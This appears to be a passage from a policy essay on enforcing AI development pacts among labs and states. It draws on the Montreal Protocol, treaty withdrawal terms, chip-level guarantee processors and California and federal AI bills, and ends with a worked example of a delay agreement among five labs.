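Each new member strengthened the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on non-members. Suppose a country earns 100 a year from exports that the restrictions would affect, and saves 30 a year by continuing to use CFCs. It is better off joining once members buy more than 30% of those exports. When one country joins, the members' share of the market grows, which may be enough to make the next country join.

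Cheap substitutes made joining easier. If they meant the same country saved only 5 by staying out, rather than 30, it would join once members bought just over 5% of its exports. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs by redesigning how it made electronics. In 1989 DuPont expected technologies that didn't use fluorocarbons to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and by 1993 it expected 49%. Developed countries also moved faster, agreeing to phase out the main CFCs by the end of 1995.

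World production and consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, had fallen by about 60% by 1993. The OECD says the effects of the trade restrictions can't be separated from those of the funding. But China's consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, partly because the treaty gave it extra time to comply, and smuggling became serious enough that members agreed in 1997 to require licences for imports and exports.

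States could similarly deny chips, cloud services or customers to labs that refused to join an AI pact. They could also copy an exemption in UNEP's *Article 4*, which lets members trade with a non-member that meets the treaty's limits and submits data to prove it. A small lab could then keep its customers by following the pact's rules, without joining a group run by its competitors.

The substitute is harder to copy. A manufacturer could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but a lab that delays a model has nothing comparable to sell in its place. Safety research that removed the need for long delays would help most. Until such research succeeds, an AI pact would have to rely more on penalties, and members would have to be willing to enforce them against companies whose products their own voters use.

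### Measurements that shorten the lag

A lab that cheats gains more the longer it takes the others to notice. The Montreal Protocol's reporting system would be far too slow for AI. By August 1997, only 113 of 161 countries had reported their data for 1995, a delay long enough for a lab to train several models.

Members of an AI pact should agree in advance on something inspectors can measure in the same way everywhere, such as chip counts, electricity use or the number of operations in a training run. Suppose a lab with 50,000 chips says half of them are idle. If a busy chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and an idle one draws 0.4, the meter should read about 45 megawatts. A reading of 70 would mean all the chips are busy.

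The meter can't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Embedded evaluators could find out without watching every day. If they have a 50% chance each month of discovering a secret training run, it has a 12.5% chance of going unnoticed for three months.

### Leaving slowly, and answering in proportion

A notice period gives the other members time to respond before a departure takes effect. Governments have chosen very different terms:

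| Agreement | Notice | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | One member's notice ended the treaty for everyone. |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | The state must say which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year | A member must first have been subject to the limits for four years, and the others stay bound. |
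| Draft treaty on superintelligence, 2025 | Twelve months | The state must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that, in effect, lets a state leave the treaty but not the restrictions. Members could respond to dangerous development first with trade restrictions and eventually with sabotage or military force against data centres. That would make leaving very risky for a weak state. But a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres may not be believable, and a government might refuse to join a treaty it can never really leave.

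A notice period also works only if the departing member respects it. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. For an AI pact, the notice period should be at least as long as the other members need to prepare their own training run, and inspectors should stay until the notice period ends.

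If a member breaks the rules without leaving, the others need a response short of ending the pact. Suppose inspectors have a 2% chance each month of wrongly accusing a given lab. With five labs, a pact that ended at the first accusation would have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of collapsing within a year, even if nobody cheated. If a second, independent inspection had to confirm each accusation, that chance would fall to about 2%, although the check would also give a real cheat more time.

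Suspected breaches of the Montreal Protocol go to a committee of ten members before the full membership decides whether to offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights. When Russia was unable to phase out CFCs by the end of 1995, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and made aid depend on progress, but kept their own limits. Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000.

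Labs could adopt a similar rule. If one lab trained for two weeks during a delay, each of the others could start up to two weeks early. This would remove the cheat's lead without ending the delay. A fine would need to be larger than the gain, because some cheating goes unnoticed. If cheating is worth $10 million and inspectors catch half of it, the fine has to exceed $20 million. A graded response would be too weak if a two-week lead could decide the race.

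### Putting the rules in the chips

Inspectors can be slow, and a government can expel them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes giving each AI chip a second, secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case. Outsiders could then verify what the chip had done without visiting the data centre. For example, this *guarantee processor* could prove that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size.

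Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, the owner keeps control of the chip. If a state starts a forbidden training run, the others find out and have to decide what to do. If the agreement also enforces compliance, the chip itself blocks forbidden jobs, using a set of rules that members can update with digital signatures.

Suppose the chips also needed a new licence every 30 days. A state that left with 10,000 H200 chips would have at most a month to use them, enough for about 10²⁵ operations, as in the earlier cloud example. Without the licence requirement, it could use the same chips for years.

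An agreement may be stable if each side can respond quickly to a departure, because leaving then brings little advantage. Suppose a state leaves and starts a training run that takes 100 days. If its rival notices at once and starts an equally fast run five days later, the state has gained only a five-day lead and has brought back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. In the proposal's game-theoretic model, such agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want and how likely a catastrophe is.

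That seems right if both sides fear a catastrophe and five days is too short to win. But a fast response also means that a false alarm could restart the race within days, so hardware doesn't remove the need for a second check. Who can change the rules also matters. Requiring every member to approve an update gives each one a veto, but if a large majority is enough, members outside it may worry that the majority will use the rules to restrict their chips.

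The chips would also be hard to trust. American intelligence agencies have been suspected of deliberately weakening encryption standards, and a rival might suspect that a security processor designed in America had been weakened too. The proposal suggests that two blocs could each make a processor for the chip, which would shut down if the two processors' outputs disagreed. This might raise the extra cost from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

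Inspectors would also have to test finished chips. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one sabotaged chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. A hundred chips would be too few to train a frontier model, but a single compromised chip might be enough to steal such a model.

The technology isn't ready for a treaty between rivals. Companies already use security processors for other purposes, and engineers could adapt some of those designs. Protection against physical tampering is less mature, and commercial designs are built to resist attackers less determined than a government. Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that some ideas for governing compute were at the pilot stage while others still needed basic research. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would be a much simpler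 step.

Even a perfect design would take years to matter, because most chips already in use would lack it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the guarantee processor, half the stock would have it after one year and seven-eighths after three. Members would still have to register the old chips and track where they went.

### Replacing consent with law

A law would bind labs whether or not each one agreed. California's SB 53 holds a lab to its safety framework even if a rival ignores its own. But labs can influence a law while legislators are writing it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, since a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in under 11 minutes.

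In November 2026 California's government proposed going much further, by setting baseline safety standards and requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

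Lawmakers introduced a package of bills on 7 December, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Two of the bills would change what a lab has to do whatever its rivals promise:

| Bill | What it would require |
|---|---|
| AB 1 | Embedded evaluators at frontier labs, with stronger enforcement than SB 53 |
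| SB 27 | A cap on the share of compute a lab spends on AI research, a minimum for safety and security, and a wait before a new model can help with that research |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both bills and says SB 27 could seriously slow progress because it might also let the government set speed limits. He expects good objections to its main provisions, including that a cap on the share of compute doesn't cap the amount. Under a 30% cap, a lab with 100,000 chips could use 30,000 for AI research, or 60,000 if it doubled its total chips.

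A lab might respond to a strict Californian law by moving its headquarters to Texas. It would probably still have to follow rules about what it sells in California, and few labs would want to give up Californian customers. But a limit on research inside the company would be harder to apply if the lab's staff and data centres were all outside California.

A state's policy can also change. Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety rules in September 2026, two years after vetoing tougher ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign the December bills. A later legislature could repeal them.

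New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. These laws are useful backups if California repeals its own, but Congress could override all three at once. A bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

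The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A federal law would make it harder for a lab to escape regulation by moving to another state. But audits and reports alone would not make a lab slow down, so the act could do more harm than good if it replaced a stricter state limit.

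Neither California nor Congress can make a Chinese lab obey a limit. If American labs had to slow down while Chinese labs caught up, Congress would come under pressure to repeal the limit.

### Redesigning a five-lab delay

Suppose Fir, Hazel, Larch, Maple and Oak are evenly matched labs that agree to delay their next models by six months. Each lab needs three months to train a model. The first draft of their agreement is one sentence, in which each lab promises to wait for as long as all the others do, and it includes no inspections.

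Hazel starts training in secret on the first day and releases its model three months later. The others find out from the release, abandon the delay and start training, so they finish three months behind Hazel.

The labs move their promises on security and evaluators into a separate agreement, so Hazel's breach no longer ends those promises. They also replace "all the others" with "at least four labs", so one lab's exit doesn't release the rest. But the four remaining labs would probably not wait long while Hazel trains.

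Next, the labs let evaluators into every lab. If the evaluators discover Hazel's run after one month and the others start training then, Hazel's lead shrinks from three months to one. The labs also agree that if one of them breaks the delay, the others may start training only as early as it did. This keeps a two-week breach from ending the whole delay, but it does little about a run that Hazel refuses to stop.

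Suppose cloud providers also agree to withdraw 30% of Hazel's chips once the evaluators confirm the breach. The remaining two months of work then take 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9 months. Hazel finishes about 3.9 months after it started and the others finish at four months, so its lead shrinks to about four days. This depends on the providers keeping their promise, so the labs now rely on a second coalition as well as their own.

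If Hazel wants to leave openly, a three-month notice period lets the others prepare. All five can start on the same day, and Hazel finishes more than a month after the rest because it has 30% fewer chips.

| Change | Failure it removes | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the security promises | One breach ends every safeguard | The delay can still collapse |
| Require four labs instead of five | One exit legally releases everyone | The other four may still want to leave |
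| Admit evaluators | A secret run stays hidden until release | An open exit |
| Limit each response to the size of the breach | A small breach or false alarm ends the delay | A lab that won't stop |
| Withdraw chips | Leaving brings a long lead | Another supplier may step in |
| Require three months' notice | The others have no time to prepare | A lab may ignore the notice |
| Use chips that need a monthly licence | A lab finishes a forbidden run after losing its licence | Older chips have no such control |
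| Make the delay a law | A lab can leave by changing its mind | Repeal, and labs abroad |

The first six changes mostly reduce what Hazel gains by leaving. If it leaves anyway, the others may start training too, which would end the delay. The changes also do nothing about a sixth lab that never joined, or a court ruling that the agreement is illegal. The joint inspections and the loss of chips would make that ruling more likely.

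If the labs could make only two of the changes soon, evaluators and a notice period would probably be the best choice. Neither requires new chips or an act of Congress. With both, a lab that left openly would gain no head start, and a lab that cheated would gain about one month instead of three.
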